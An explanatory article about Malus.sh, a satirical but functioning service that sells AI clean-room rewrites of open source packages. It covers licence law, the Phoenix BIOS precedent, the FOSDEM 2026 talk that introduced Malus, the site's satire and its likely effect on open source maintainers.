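# Malus.sh: a satire of AI and open source that is also a working business

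## Open source licences, clean-room copying and the two makers

Malus (pronounced "malice") is a website, malus.sh, that sells AI-written replacements for open source software. A customer uploads a dependency manifest, a file listing the outside packages a program uses, and pays a fee. AI models then write new versions of those packages, supposedly free of the original licence conditions. Dylan Ayrey and Mike Nolan announced the service in a conference talk in early 2026. The site is written in the voice of MalusCorp, a fictional corporation delighted to be rid of open source.

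Malus.sh is a joke about what AI may do to open source, but it also charges customers and delivers what they order. 404 Media's *This AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright* reports that the satire "also does exactly what it advertises" and that a real limited liability company makes money from it. Plagiarism Today's *Cleanroom as a Service* (2026) also treats the site as tongue-in-cheek and says it takes money from clients, as the YouTube channel The PrimeTime had found.

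Open source software costs nothing to download, but people may still pay for a copy of it because of the obligations its users have to its authors.

### What users of open source code owe

Copyright covers code as soon as someone writes it. Nobody else may copy, change or distribute the code without the author's permission, even if the author has posted it publicly. An open source licence gives everyone that permission in advance, with conditions. A user who ignores the conditions loses the permission, and any further copying is copyright infringement. The conditions therefore apply only to uses that copyright covers.

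Permissive licences have the lightest conditions. The MIT licence lets a company put the code in a closed commercial product if it includes the author's copyright notice and the licence text. The Apache licence adds a grant of patent rights and a duty to mark changed files, but its main condition is also attribution, which means naming the original authors. This condition is easy to meet for one package, but a commercial product may contain hundreds, each with its own notice, so companies buy scanning software to keep track of them.

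Copyleft licences go further. Under the best known, the GNU General Public License (GPL), anyone may sell a program that contains GPL code, but whoever distributes it must offer the people who receive it the source code of the whole program, under the GPL. A company can therefore build on other people's work but can't make the result closed when it distributes it. A looser version for libraries, the LGPL, lets a closed program use an open library as long as changes to the library itself stay open.

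The GPL's duties, however, begin only when someone distributes the program. A company that modifies a GPL program, runs it on its own servers and lets customers use it through a browser doesn't have to share the source, because it hasn't given anyone a copy. The Affero GPL (AGPL) closes this gap by requiring anyone who modifies a program and lets people use it over a network to offer those people the modified source.

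Some companies ban the AGPL outright for this reason. A firm that sells access to software on its own servers has little trouble with the GPL, but the AGPL affects its main business. Lawyers also find it hard to say where an AGPL component ends and the firm's own program begins. If the two count as one work, the firm may owe its customers the source code for all of it. A mistake doesn't automatically force the firm to release its code, since it can remove the component and deal with the copyright claim, but a ban is simpler than arguing over the claim. Nolan told the conference audience that many companies now have such a ban, although the Open Source Initiative, the body that certifies open source licences, has approved the AGPL. These companies are the imagined customers of Malus.

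### Ideas, expression and a book about ledgers

The legal theory behind the service comes from a dispute over book-keeping. Charles Selden wrote a book that explained an accounting system, with blank ledger forms for readers who wanted to use it. Another author, Baker, later sold account books that worked in much the same way, with the columns and headings arranged differently, and Selden's widow sued. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baker v. Selden*, Justice Joseph Bradley found for Baker. Selden's copyright covered his explanation of the system and gave his heirs no monopoly on the system itself. Anyone who wants to own a method has to apply for a patent. And because nobody could practise the system without ruled pages something like Selden's, other people could use such pages too. (The case goes by two years. It belongs to the term that began in October 1879, and the U.S. Supreme Court decided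 it on 19 January 1880.)

Lawyers call this the line between idea and expression, and Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act of 1976. In software, the idea is roughly what a program does and the expression is the code that does it. Plagiarism Today gives the example of a function that checks whether a user has typed valid input. Copyright can protect a particular piece of code that performs this check, but not the idea of the check.

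Copyright is a worse fit for software than for books. Readers of a novel care about the words, but most users of a program never see the code and care only about what the program does, which copyright doesn't protect.

A second principle is that infringement requires copying. If two programmers independently write the same ten lines, neither has infringed the other's copyright. A defendant who can prove that the programmer never saw the original therefore has a defence even when the two programs match. Clean-room copying relies on both principles. One party studies the original and writes a specification that describes what the program does but contains none of its code. Another party, who has not seen the original, builds a new program from the specification alone.

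### Phoenix and the IBM BIOS

The standard example is Phoenix Technologies, a small Boston software company that copied the IBM PC's BIOS in the 1980s. The BIOS is the program on a chip that starts the computer and carries requests between the hardware and the operating system. PC software depended on it, so a rival machine needed a BIOS that behaved identically.

IBM had printed the complete BIOS source code in its technical reference manual, and some makers of PC clones copied it. IBM accused Corona Data Systems, Eagle Computer and Handwell of infringement, and all three had to write new versions. In August 1983 a federal appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* that copyright protects a computer's built-in software as it protects other programs. After that, a clone maker needed a BIOS that did everything IBM's did and that nobody could accuse it of copying.

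Phoenix went about it as follows.

1. Engineers read IBM's listing and worked out what each part of the BIOS did. Having read it, they could not write any of the replacement.
2. They wrote a specification of the interface: the points at which other programs call the BIOS, what those programs hand over and what they should get back. It contained no IBM code.
3. Phoenix gave the specification to a programmer who had never seen the listing. This programmer's experience was with a Texas Instruments processor, the TMS9900, and not with the Intel chips in IBM's machine, which made any accidental resemblance to IBM's code still less likely.
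4. Phoenix kept a record of everything that passed between the two sides, so that it could prove the separation in court.

Accounts differ on how many programmers worked on the clean side. Phoenix's 1984 publicity described one, while History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios* quotes a version with several. Nolan, who with Ayrey interviewed one of the Phoenix engineers, said they had heard that the two sides were not kept entirely separate in practice.

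History of Information dates the project from 1983 to May 1984, when the BIOS went on the market. Ayrey and Nolan estimate that the engineering took about four months. By either account, the job took months of skilled work, and that expense later did a lot to protect open source. A company might spend that much to enter the PC market, but it would be unlikely to do so just to avoid printing an author's name in a text file. Malus is based on the premise that AI has cut the job to minutes.

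Phoenix's investment paid off when it licensed the BIOS to manufacturers for $290,000 each. Companies such as Hewlett-Packard and Tandy could then build compatible machines without doing the copying themselves. The EFF, a digital rights group, argues that Phoenix's work stopped IBM from shutting out competitors, despite IBM's wealth and brand. Malus offers the same procedure to corporations that want to copy from volunteers, whereas Phoenix was a small firm copying from a much larger one.

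### Did a court approve the method?

No court ever ruled on the Phoenix BIOS, because IBM never sued Phoenix over it, but people who retell the story often say or imply that a court approved what the company did. Plagiarism Today, for instance, mentions court findings that reverse engineering is legal and goes straight on to Phoenix, so a reader could easily take the findings to be about Phoenix. Phoenix could show nervous customers an insurance policy from the Hartford, which covered it for $2 million against copyright suits. The policy shows that an insurer thought the risk acceptable, which is some evidence that the method was sound but is not a legal precedent.

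An American trial court first accepted a clean-room argument in 1989, in a dispute between the chipmakers Intel and NEC over microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. Judge William Gray ruled that NEC had not infringed Intel's copyright, though the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory* records that Intel was pleased too, since Gray also held that copyright covers microcode. NEC had not followed a strict clean-room procedure for the microcode it sold. For the trial, it hired an outside contractor to write new microcode from a specification in a clean room, as evidence. The contractor's version resembled Intel's in places, and Gray concluded that the similarities came from what the chip had to do.

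Later rulings favoured reverse engineering even more, but on other grounds. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), an appeals court ruled for Connectix even though its engineers had read and copied Sony's code while they worked. Connectix won on fair use, a separate defence that permits some copying. The law does not require a clean room, and using one gives a company good evidence of independent work, but not immunity. A clean room is no defence against patent claims, because a person can infringe a patent without having seen the invention.

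The evidence also depends on the claim that the second party never saw the original. Phoenix could make that claim about a TMS9900 programmer, but it is much harder to make about an AI model whose training data may have included the packages it is replacing. Critics of Malus call this the training data objection.

### Ayrey and Nolan

Neither maker is an outsider to open source. Ayrey wrote TruffleHog, a tool that searches code for passwords and access keys that programmers have accidentally left in it. According to FOSDEM's *Dylan Ayrey* (2026), the speaker's page for the conference where Malus first appeared, he built it after noticing how commonly such secrets leak through Git, the system most programmers use to store and share code. Expa (2023), an investment firm writing about the company, gives a compatible but more practical motive: Ayrey was unemployed in 2016 and wanted a tool to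 help him earn bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to people who report security flaws.

Ayrey later worked on Netflix's security team and then co-founded Truffle Security, which builds products around TruffleHog. Press reports, including PC Gamer's *In the long list of awful things AI might lead to*, tend to call him the founder rather than a co-founder. TruffleHog is licensed under the AGPL, which many companies ban, so Ayrey has a direct interest in whether copyleft survives.

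Nolan's background is in humanitarian work and academia. FOSDEM's *Mike Nolan* (2026) describes Nolan as a software architect and social scientist who studies the political economy of technology, meaning who owns it, who does the work and who profits. Nolan's recent papers include one on how layoffs affect open source communities. Nolan's day job is with the nature and climate programme of the UN Development Programme. Before that, Nolan was associate director of Open@RIT, the open source office of the Rochester Institute of Technology, and worked for Amazon, GIPHY, UNICEF and the International Rescue Committee. Nolan also directs the Federation of Humanitarian Technologists.

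### From the talk to the headlines

The two presented Malus on Saturday 31 January 2026 at FOSDEM, an annual gathering of open source developers in Brussels. Their talk, "Let's end open source together with this one simple trick", had a 50-minute slot in the early evening, in the law and policy track.

Wide attention came almost six weeks later. On 12 March the programmer and blogger Simon Willison linked to the site in *MALUS* (2026), calling it "brutal satire" and admitting that it took him a moment to confirm it was a joke. That month the site and the talk also set off a long argument on Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers. Plagiarism Today examined the copyright claims on 24 March, and PC Gamer covered the story on 1 April. On 21 April, 404 Media reported that the joke had a real company behind it.

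## The talk that introduced Malus at FOSDEM in January 2026

Ayrey and Nolan perform their talk as a two-person play. For the first half hour they are colleagues explaining a legal method and its history. Then Nolan decides to get rich from it, Ayrey objects, and their partnership breaks up. There was little sign of this in the programme. In the abstract of *Let's end open source together with this one simple trick*, they promised to demonstrate clean-rooming on a large scale and asked what it means that AI agents can already recreate 90% of the open source supply chain in seconds. They gave no source for the 90% figure.

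Anyone can watch the recording of the talk, since FOSDEM has put online every video it thought worth publishing, according to LWN's *All FOSDEM 2026 videos are online* (2026). The claim on the Malus site that only paying customers can have the recording is a joke.

### Left-pad and the two chatbots

The first example is left-pad, a JavaScript package of a few lines that pads text to a given length. In 2016 its maintainer deleted it from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages, and software around the world that depended on it stopped building. Ayrey tells the audience that the maintainer did this on purpose and knew what would break, and that they don't need to know why. He adds that left-pad had no licence at the time, so nobody had permission to distribute it.

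The talk leaves out why he withdrew his packages. He was protesting npm's decision to take the name of another of his packages, kik, and give it to a company called Kik. Without that detail he looks like a vandal, and Nolan later describes other maintainers in much the same way.

Ayrey and Nolan propose having AI rewrite left-pad, which has a hostile maintainer and a licence problem. A chatbot that has read the code might copy a line or two, which would be infringement, so they use two chats. In the first, they paste the source code into ChatGPT and ask for a detailed specification that contains none of it. The specification is longer than the library. They then paste the specification into a new chat and ask for a program.

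The demonstration follows Phoenix's procedure, with a chat window in place of each engineer. The second chat has no record of the first. But both use models from the same company, and left-pad had been on the public web for years before those models were trained, so they may have already seen its code. Neither speaker raises this objection during the demonstration.

The website instead describes a first AI that reads only public documentation, such as README files and type definitions, and never the source code, according to Techstrong's *Could AI Reverse Engineer Open Source into the Public Domain*. One programmer who had followed the talk called the mismatch "fishy" in *Malus and the "Death of Opensource"*, a thread on a forum for users of the Zig programming language. An AI that reads the code can record undocumented behaviour that other programs rely on, but it may also carry some of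 the author's expression into the specification. Reading only the documentation reduces that risk but makes the AI more likely to produce something incompatible.

### Copyright from the monks to Phoenix

The talk then moves to a costumed history of copyright, which Ayrey starts with monks in the fifteenth century. Before printing, copying a book took about as much work as writing it out the first time, and the same was true of a statue or a painting. Printing presses made copying books easier, first for kings and the church and later for private publishers. The publishers informally agreed not to reprint each other's books, then broke those agreements. Ayrey shows the audience a pirated book from 1708.

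Britain's Parliament responded with the Statute of Anne, the first copyright law. According to Ayrey, Parliament wanted to break up the publishers' monopolies by giving rights to authors, but authors sold the rights along with the manuscript. Judges then had to decide whether a translation, a summary or a version full of synonyms counted as a copy, and their rulings were inconsistent.

He says the French instead saw copyright as something an author deserves for having done the work. He asks the audience whether open source maintainers have a moral right to their code, or whether copyright is an economic tool for getting more code written. People who hold the first view will mind losing attribution even if software stays plentiful, while those who hold the second will mind only if the loss leads to less or worse software.

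The talk then covers *Baker v. Selden*, Victor Hugo's fury at the Brussels printers who pirated his books, and the Berne Convention of 1886, which made copyright international. In the 1970s Congress made copyright automatic. Ayrey points out that this was awkward for programmers who wanted to give their work away, because they now needed a lawyer to write a licence. The GPL solved the problem in the 1980s with standard terms they could attach to any program. Nolan then tells the story of Phoenix.

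Some of the history in the talk is wrong. Ayrey says the French gave authors their rights in perpetuity, but the French law of 1793 gave an author's heirs only ten years. He puts the computer game Spacewar in the 1970s, although programmers at MIT wrote it in 1962. He says Franklin, the company that lost to Apple in court, spent almost four years on a messy clean-room rewrite and then ran out of money. Franklin failed in computers but survived as a maker of electronic dictionaries.

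Nolan makes a more important mistake about Compaq. He tells the audience that lawsuits destroyed Compaq and other firms that reimplemented IBM's BIOS, and that Phoenix escaped because it had a new idea. But Compaq had already built its own BIOS by the clean-room method. It sold $111 million worth of computers in its first year and lasted until Hewlett-Packard bought it in 2002. 404 Media, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Tool Rips Off Open Source Software Without Violating Copyright*, credits the method to Columbia Data Products in 1982. Phoenix's contribution was to license its BIOS to any manufacturer that wanted one. The talk makes the clean room look like one engineer's clever way to avoid a lawsuit, when several firms had found that they could afford it.

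### What they say they copied, and how fast

Throughout the talk, the two speakers present things they have copied with AI. The table compares their times with the time they say an earlier copyist needed.

| Original | AI-made replacement | Time claimed | Earlier copyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| left-pad | New package from two prompts | None given | None |
| Selden's accounting book | Rewritten edition, on sale on Amazon | About 10 minutes | Baker: perhaps a year or more |
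| *Les Misérables*, the musical | New lyrics based on Hugo's novel | None given | None |
| Spacewar | Version that runs in a web browser | About 3 seconds | None |
| Apple II | Replacement software, running in an emulator | About an hour | Franklin: almost four years |
| Log4j, node-ipc, colors.js and faker.js | Replacement packages | None given | None |

All the times come from the makers, and they measure different things. Ayrey says that the AI rewrote Selden's book in a few seconds and that most of the ten minutes went on an argument with Nolan about the cover.

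*Could AI Reverse Engineer Open Source into the Public Domain* reports another figure from the open letter on the Malus site, where the speakers estimate that AI could do Phoenix's four months of work in under five minutes. They don't show a copy of IBM's BIOS in the talk. The nearest thing to it is the Apple II, which took them about an hour and which Ayrey calls by far the hardest thing they tried. An hour is still far less than four months, so their argument still holds. But the comparison favors the AI, because Phoenix's four months included a long back-and-forth to get the BIOS working, while the talk includes no tests of how well the new versions match the originals.

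Ayrey is openly surprised that the Apple II copy works at all. It accepts commands, which is impressive for an hour's work. But Franklin needed a machine that would run the programs people had already bought for their Apples, which is much harder.

The copies are even weaker as legal demonstrations. The copyrights on Selden's book, registered in 1859, and Hugo's novel expired long ago, so anyone may reprint either one word for word without AI. Ayrey boasts that the new Spacewar is almost pixel-accurate, but copying a recent commercial game that closely would be a legal risk, because copyright also covers what appears on the screen.

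### The argument from labour

The history leads up to an interview with one of the Phoenix engineers, whom Ayrey and Nolan call Dave. They showed him their copies and asked whether he saw copyright as a moral right or an economic tool. He answered that if people have invested in developing a product, others shouldn't be able to just copy it and make the investment worthless. They pointed out that this sounded a lot like what he had done to IBM. He defended himself by saying that Phoenix had put work into its version, even if less than IBM had put into the original.

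Nolan tells the audience that Baker made the same argument and that the court ruled for him because of it. The speakers then argue that the law let people take ideas from each other because expressing an idea afresh took real work. AI removes that work, they say, and with it the reason for allowing this. Ayrey asks whether the judges of 1880, or the legislators of the 1700s, would have drawn the same line if they had known that a machine could reword a book in seconds.

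This is a mistaken account of *Baker v. Selden*. Justice Bradley ruled for Baker because copyright doesn't cover the method a book explains, however quickly a competitor can copy that method, and not because Baker had worked hard. Effort doesn't excuse copying elsewhere in copyright law either. Someone who spends three years translating a novel without permission infringes the author's copyright, as does someone who photocopies it in an afternoon.

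Ayrey also says that Baker rewrote Selden's book in his own words, but the dispute was about ledger forms. The AI-written edition on Amazon rewords the whole book. The court did not decide whether that would have been lawful while Selden's copyright lasted, and it might not have been. Ayrey tells the audience that copyright protects an author's exact words, but American courts have long held that it protects more than that, because otherwise a plagiarist could escape liability by making small changes.

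The argument works much better as a claim about policy, which doesn't depend on any judge having cared about labour. A company that wants to use a copyleft library in a closed product can accept the licence, do without the library or pay programmers to write a replacement. The company is free to use every idea in the library, but if a replacement takes six months to write, the licence still has a good deal of practical force. It has almost no practical force if the replacement takes ten minutes.

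Malus doesn't show that the law should start protecting what programs do, because open source itself relies on the freedom to copy what other programs do. The GNU project, which produced the GPL, began as an effort to write a free replacement for the commercial operating system Unix. A law that stopped Malus by protecting the behaviour of software could also have stopped GNU.

### Nolan's sales pitch

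After the interview, Ayrey asks whether this kind of copying is ethical, even if it is legal. Nolan replies that the better question is whether they can get rich from it. Ayrey can't see who would pay, since open source is free, so Nolan explains what open source costs.

In one of Nolan's stories, an engineer is about to carve the Christmas ham when an alert comes in about Log4j, a logging library used in a huge amount of business software. The story refers to a real flaw from December 2021 that let attackers take over a system by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. Some systems are still vulnerable. In Nolan's next story, a maintainer is at a friend's wedding when a worm gets into their JavaScript package, and strangers who have never paid for it send angry emails demanding a fix. This worm was also real. It was called Shai-Hulud 2.0 and spread through hundreds of npm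 packages.

Nolan also complains on the maintainers' behalf. Google used AI to find security flaws in FFmpeg, a video tool that volunteers maintain. One flaw affected only a format used by a single decades-old video game, but the volunteers still came under pressure to fix it. Companies' open source specialists struggle to justify their jobs and have lost them disproportionately in recent layoffs. Some companies have contributors sign over their copyright, which lets the company change the licence later.

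Nolan then turns to maintainers who attacked their own users. The maintainer of node-ipc added code that wiped files on computers with Russian or Belarusian IP addresses, to protest the invasion of Ukraine. In 2022 the maintainer of colors.js and faker.js sabotaged both because large companies used his work and never paid him, and this broke a development tool at Amazon. Nolan compares running a stranger's code to taking candy from a stranger, and Ayrey concedes the point.

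Nolan has copies of Log4j and each of the sabotaged packages ready, and says the problem is now gone. The complaints are real, and many in a FOSDEM audience would have made them themselves. Nolan first expresses sympathy for overworked volunteers, then proposes getting rid of them.

The copies wouldn't solve much. The Log4j attack abused a feature that looked up addresses found inside log messages and could load code from them. A specification covering everything Log4j did would include that feature, so a faithful copy would be open to the same attack. Nolan promises packages free of CVEs, the numbered entries in a public catalogue of known security flaws. A new package has no entries because nobody has examined it yet. A company could have avoided the sabotaged versions of colors.js and node-ipc by staying on the previous ones. It could also have maintained the original code of Log4j, colors.js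 or faker.js itself, since all three have permissive licences. Clean-rooming adds little here except the removal of the author's name. It makes the most difference with copyleft code, which the pitch covers only briefly.

### The payment link

Ayrey's resistance weakens as the pitch goes on. He accepts that some companies would buy. He asks whether Nolan has changed the slides, and Nolan admits to minor adjustments. When Ayrey calls the idea exploitative, Nolan says that someone else will do it if they don't, that real companies are already discussing it, and that AI models have become good enough in the past six months.

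Ayrey then falls back on a practical doubt, that copying a few packages is far from copying everything on a company's list of software components. Nolan reminds him that he first proposed the talk after MongoDB used AI to rework part of TruffleHog, then announces that malus.sh can now, for a fee, do this for the whole list.

Ayrey asks whether this is real and whether people in the room with laptops open could pay right now. Nolan says yes. Ayrey says he thought they had only built a proof of concept, and is appalled that Nolan has connected it to Stripe, the payments company. He wants to know where the money goes.

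Nolan makes this claim in character during a comic quarrel, so an audience could easily take it for another joke. The Techstrong article still described Malus as a mock site for a fake service. Nolan has since confirmed the claim out of character, telling 404 Media that a customer who pays through Stripe does get the code.

The quarrel is more interesting because Nolan, who plays the profiteer, is the one with the career in humanitarian work. Ayrey brings this up on stage, asking how someone who left Amazon ten years ago to work for very little in open source could now want to destroy it. Nolan answers that open source has lost, that years of advocacy have achieved nothing, and that it's time to make a little money while AI burns the whole thing down. This is more persuasive than greed would be, because many people in the room had made the same choice as Nolan and could have had the same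 doubts about it.

Ayrey argues almost entirely on moral grounds. He says it's wrong to keep what people's code does, throw away the code itself and profit from their labour. He had set the legal question aside before the pitch began, and he never asks whether the AI had already seen the code or whether a court would accept two chats as a clean room. Without those objections, Nolan's plan looks more secure than it is.

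Ayrey finally asks why Nolan chose to announce this at FOSDEM, of all conferences. Nolan says it was market research, because the law and policy track attracts lawyers who advise many of Malus's future customers. Ayrey says he has to stop it, and Nolan asks what tool or system he could use. The obvious answer is an open source licence, which is what the service claims to get around. Ayrey admits he would like to slap Nolan but doubts the organisers would approve. Then he apologises and says he needs a minute to himself.

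The audience then hears a passage from *The Black Swan*, Nassim Nicholas Taleb's book about rare and unexpected events. A farmer feeds a turkey every day, and each meal makes it more confident that people are looking after it, until the Wednesday before Thanksgiving. The turkey presumably stands for maintainers who trust their licences because those licences have held for forty years. The talk then seems to jump to a time when open source is a distant memory. Someone reminisces about a man called Richard something, who thought that it should all be free. This must be Richard Stallman, who started the free software movement and wrote the GPL.

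## What the website and its open letter say, and where the satire lies

On stage, Ayrey objects each time Nolan goes too far, but nobody does so on malus.sh, so readers have to come up with the objections themselves. The home page is an advertisement in the voice of MalusCorp, and Nolan signs the open letter, "Thank You for Your Service", as the corporation's chief executive.

Some readers took a while to see that the site was satire. Besse's *Clean Room as a Service* shared it on the forum Lemmy in early March 2026 under the site's own headline, "Finally, liberation from open source license obligations". One person replied that they couldn't tell if it was real, because every genuine AI start-up reads like satire. Willison quoted the same headline and the lines below it on 12 March. A week later, the blog post *GPL Violation as a Service* (2026) also quoted those lines, so the wording stayed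 the same while the site was becoming known. Its writer first took the site for sarcasm, then decided it was sincere, and finally added a note that it was satire after all.

### An advertisement without the euphemisms

Much of the home page would pass for ordinary marketing. In "Our proprietary AI robots independently recreate any open source project from scratch", only the word "robots" sounds silly. A lawyer arguing a clean-room defence would want the words "independently" and "from scratch". The next lines offer "legally distinct code", which sounds like a legal category but isn't one, and promise "No attribution. No copyleft. No problems."

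MalusCorp then justifies avoiding open source licences by pointing out that the maintainers "worked for free" and asking why they should get any credit. A company with this aim would normally talk about risk and compliance. MalusCorp's argument is backwards, because credit is what maintainers get instead of money, and it is almost all that a permissive licence requires.

MalusCorp also complains that some licences make companies contribute their improvements back, and adds, "Your shareholders didn't invest in your company so you could help strangers." This is a common misreading of copyleft. The GPL makes a company offer its source code to the people who receive the program, not to the original authors. *GPL Violation as a Service* replies that the shareholders didn't pay for the open source software their business runs on either.

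The satisfied customers quoted on the website are invented, as their names suggest. Chad Stockholder, engineering director at Profit First LLC, used to feel guilty about not crediting maintainers, until he remembered that "guilt doesn't show up on quarterly reports". His guilt implies that he must have been ignoring the licences before he found MalusCorp.

Another testimonial compares a $50,000 bill with $4 million in legal costs, a saving of 98.75%. It parodies the large savings that business software companies like to advertise. The saving holds only if the new code creates no legal costs of its own, and code that an AI has rewritten to escape a licence would probably create more. The $50,000 is also unrelated to the site's real prices. At a cent per kilobyte, it would pay for replacing about five gigabytes of packages.

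### Which sentences a customer could rely on

MalusCorp guarantees that if its code infringes the original licence, it will give a full refund and "relocate our corporate headquarters to international waters". It also offers indemnity through an offshore subsidiary. Software companies do sell indemnity, which means the supplier agrees to pay the customer's legal costs and damages if somebody sues over the product. But indemnity protects the customer only as far as the supplier can pay and a court can make it pay. An offshore subsidiary may have no money and be beyond the court's reach. Phoenix, by contrast, had a $2 million insurance policy.

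The disclaimer at the foot of the page takes back most of this. MalusCorp provides the service "as is", without warranty, and accepts no responsibility for "legal consequences, moral implications, or late-night guilt spirals". Apart from the mention of guilt, this is close to the disclaimer in the MIT licence. Customers who leave a maintainer offering no guarantees therefore pay MalusCorp for hardly more protection.

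Since the service works, some of these sentences are jokes and terms of sale at once.

| On the site | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chad Stockholder's testimonial | Joke | Neither he nor his company exists |
| Legal costs of $4 million against a bill of $50,000 | Joke | Invented customer, invented sums |
| Indemnity from an offshore subsidiary | Joke | It mocks a promise that real suppliers make |
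| Upload a package.json file, see a price, pay through Stripe | Working term | Customers can do it |
| "No attribution. No copyleft. No problems." | Both | The first two describe the licence on offer; the third is patter |
| Refund, and a move to international waters | Both | A shop could promise the first half |
| "As is", without warranty | Both | A standard disclaimer with a joke at the end |

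American courts don't enforce obvious jokes. In *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999), a judge ruled that no reasonable person could have taken a Pepsi commercial as a serious offer of a fighter jet for seven million loyalty points. By that standard, nobody could force MalusCorp to move out to sea. But a customer who had paid real money could reasonably expect the refund, and would have to claim it from the real company because MalusCorp doesn't exist. The refund would cover only the price of the order, which would be little help with a lawsuit.

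### The letter's list of failures

Nolan builds the letter on real events: the deletion of left-pad in 2016, the Log4j flaw of 2021 (known as Log4Shell), the sabotage of colors.js, faker.js and node-ipc in 2022, and the Shai-Hulud 2.0 worm of 2025. The talk draws on the same cases. The sales pitch leaves out how some of them ended and who was at fault.

The left-pad failure would be hard to repeat. npm restored the package within hours, then changed its rules so that authors can no longer freely delete packages that other people's software depends on.

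The letter's account of the emergency patching for Log4Shell is fair. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event*, an official US inquiry, describes Log4j as a component of millions of systems. Lanterman (2022) quotes a person who told the board that "no one in the industry was sleeping that weekend". The board also thought volunteer projects lacked the resources for secure coding and expert audits, which supports Nolan's complaint that companies depend on overstretched people.

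But according to SiliconANGLE (2022), the board credited Apache, the foundation behind Log4j, with doing many things right. Log4j's maintainers published a first fix as the flaw became public, and more over the following weeks. The delays that followed were the fault of the organisations using Log4j, many of which struggled to install the fixes. Some still hadn't finished when the board reported in July 2022. Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks* adds that organisations had chosen Log4j instead of writing their own logging code, and that they often pick established suppliers for their mature, vetted processes, but a Malus customer gives up that vetting.

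The sabotage of 2022 is better evidence for the letter, because no licence stops authors from breaking their own packages. But when the maintainer of one of these packages, faker.js, emptied it, the licence let other developers continue an earlier version as a community project without rewriting anything or asking his permission.

The letter is least accurate about Shai-Hulud 2.0, which it blames on volunteers and a weak password. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* confirms the attack and says it was first reported on 24 November 2025. The victims included companies with paid engineers. Allam, in *How we got hit by Shai-Hulud*, counts more than 25,000 affected repositories, including some belonging to the software firms PostHog and Zapier. At Allam's company, Trigger.dev, an engineer unknowingly installed an infected package, and the attacker stole credentials from the engineer's machine.

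PostHog made a different mistake. The security company Aikido found that attackers likely got in through an automated GitHub workflow that ran code from any newly proposed change, even a stranger's. PostHog had left this vulnerability open for 74 days.

The worm also hijacked 17 packages belonging to Postman, a company that makes tools for programmers. Chehab reports in *Root Cause Analysis* that the infected versions stayed available for about six hours. A company with its own rewritten copies would have been safe from them, which is a real advantage of what Malus sells, but a company that waited a day before installing new versions would have been safe too.

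### A bargain that had already failed

Still in character, Nolan uses these cases to make a serious argument. Companies get open source code for free, and in exchange they accept that its author owes them nothing: no patches, no stability and no political neutrality. The community regards this as a feature, but Nolan suggests that shareholders might call it "structural risk".

Elsewhere in the letter, Nolan addresses the maintainers and tells them they have been "almost suspiciously generous". The world economy, Nolan writes, runs on software that nobody technically owns, from people nobody technically employs, under licences nobody technically reads. Nolan calls this a miracle of cooperation and, "from a fiduciary standpoint, completely insane". The "thank you for your service" in the title can likewise be read as praise or dismissal, since Americans say it to soldiers and employers say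 it to people they are letting go.

The line about ownership is funny but wrong. If nobody owned open source software, its licences would bind no one and Malus would have nothing to sell.

Nolan's underlying argument is that maintainers gave away their work and asked for credit, or for others to share in turn, while companies took the work, gave little back and complained when it broke. On this account, the licences survived because rewriting the code cost too much, and AI has removed that cost. A service that ends the arrangement therefore only ends the pretence that it still worked. Nolan concludes that developers who believed sharing was its own reward were "right about the sharing and wrong about the reward".

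*GPL Violation as a Service* offers some support for this, although its author opposes Malus. The author reports examining the software in a flight controller from the drone maker DJI and finding code from MultiWii, a GPL project. According to the post, nobody took DJI to court over it, and the company was worth $15 billion in 2022. This is one person's account of one product. But where companies can break a copyleft licence without consequences, AI adds little to what they could already do.

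The same author rejects the part about structural risk. Closed software often comes without guaranteed maintenance too, and the supplier of an online service can change it or shut it down, yet nobody concludes that customers may have an AI rewrite the software. If customers may ignore open source licences, they may also ignore closed ones and turn commercial programs into free ones. Nolan's slogan that the future of software is neither open nor closed but "liberated" invites this reading. In practice, open source is more exposed, because anyone can download a package with its documentation and tests, while a commercial supplier usually keeps its source code secret and can afford to sue.

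A bigger problem with the claim that the bargain had already failed is that all of MalusCorp's potential customers still take licences seriously. A company that didn't care about licences would go on using the original packages for free and have no reason to pay for a way around them. Firms that ban the AGPL do so because they expect its conditions to bind them.

### Whether open source would wither

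In the letter, Nolan concedes the obvious objection that people may stop writing open source software if companies can take everything and leave out even the author's name. Saying that the bargain had already failed is a poor answer, because the bargain may have been unfair to maintainers and still have produced the software everyone uses.

The economic model in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what could happen. It covers a related change, vibe coding, in which an AI agent chooses packages and assembles a program from them, and the user may never learn which packages it chose. Developers in the model invest in building a package before they know how good it will be, then decide whether to share it. They share it if enough people will use it to bring them some reward, such as reputation, job offers or paid support work. AI makes packages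 easier to build, which encourages developers, but it also keeps users away from the project's own pages, which reduces the reward.

Suppose that a share v of all use goes through AI and that maintainers earn only from the people who use their packages directly. The number of shared packages then falls to 1 − v of its old level. The number of packages that developers build in the first place falls to

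(1 − v)^k, where k = 1 + β(1/σ − 1/θ) / (1 − β/γ).

Here β is the contribution of existing software to making new software, σ measures how readily users swap one package for another, and θ measures how readily they swap direct use for AI. A higher γ means fewer exceptionally good packages. With Koren and colleagues' preferred values (β = 1/3, σ = 1.5, θ = 3 and γ = 3), k is 1.125. If 70% of use goes through AI, developers share 70% fewer packages and build about 74% fewer. Users are about 36% worse off, even though AI makes each remaining package easier to use.

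The fall is so steep because AI reduces developers' reward per user far more than it reduces the cost of development. That cost falls by about 12%, enough to offset a loss of about 11% of the reward per user, but developers lose 70%. Something like this may have happened to Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for designing web pages. Its downloads kept rising, while its creator reported that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%.

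Malus would be harder on maintainers than vibe coding in one respect, because its customers stop using the original package altogether. A vibe coder's agent still downloads the package, and the maintainer can show the download count to a sponsor or an employer. But the model leaves out licences and people who write software mainly because they need it themselves. Its results also depend heavily on where maintainers' income comes from. Development could continue at its old level if at least 84% of that income came from grants, company contracts and other sources that don't depend on how people use the software. The exact percentages therefore don't deserve much trust, but the mechanism is plausible, and Nolan's reply doesn't counter it.

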